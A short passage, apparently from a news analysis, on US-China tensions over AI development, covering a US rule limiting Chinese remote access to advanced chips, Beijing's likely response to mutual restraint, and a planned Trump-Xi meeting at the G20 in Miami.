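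Washington is willing to slow AI development in China. Beijing objected to a US rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beijing could see an American proposal for mutual restraint as an attempt to preserve a lead that export controls already protect. It would probably ask for the chips in return, but Bessent had just described that lead as America's best defence. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
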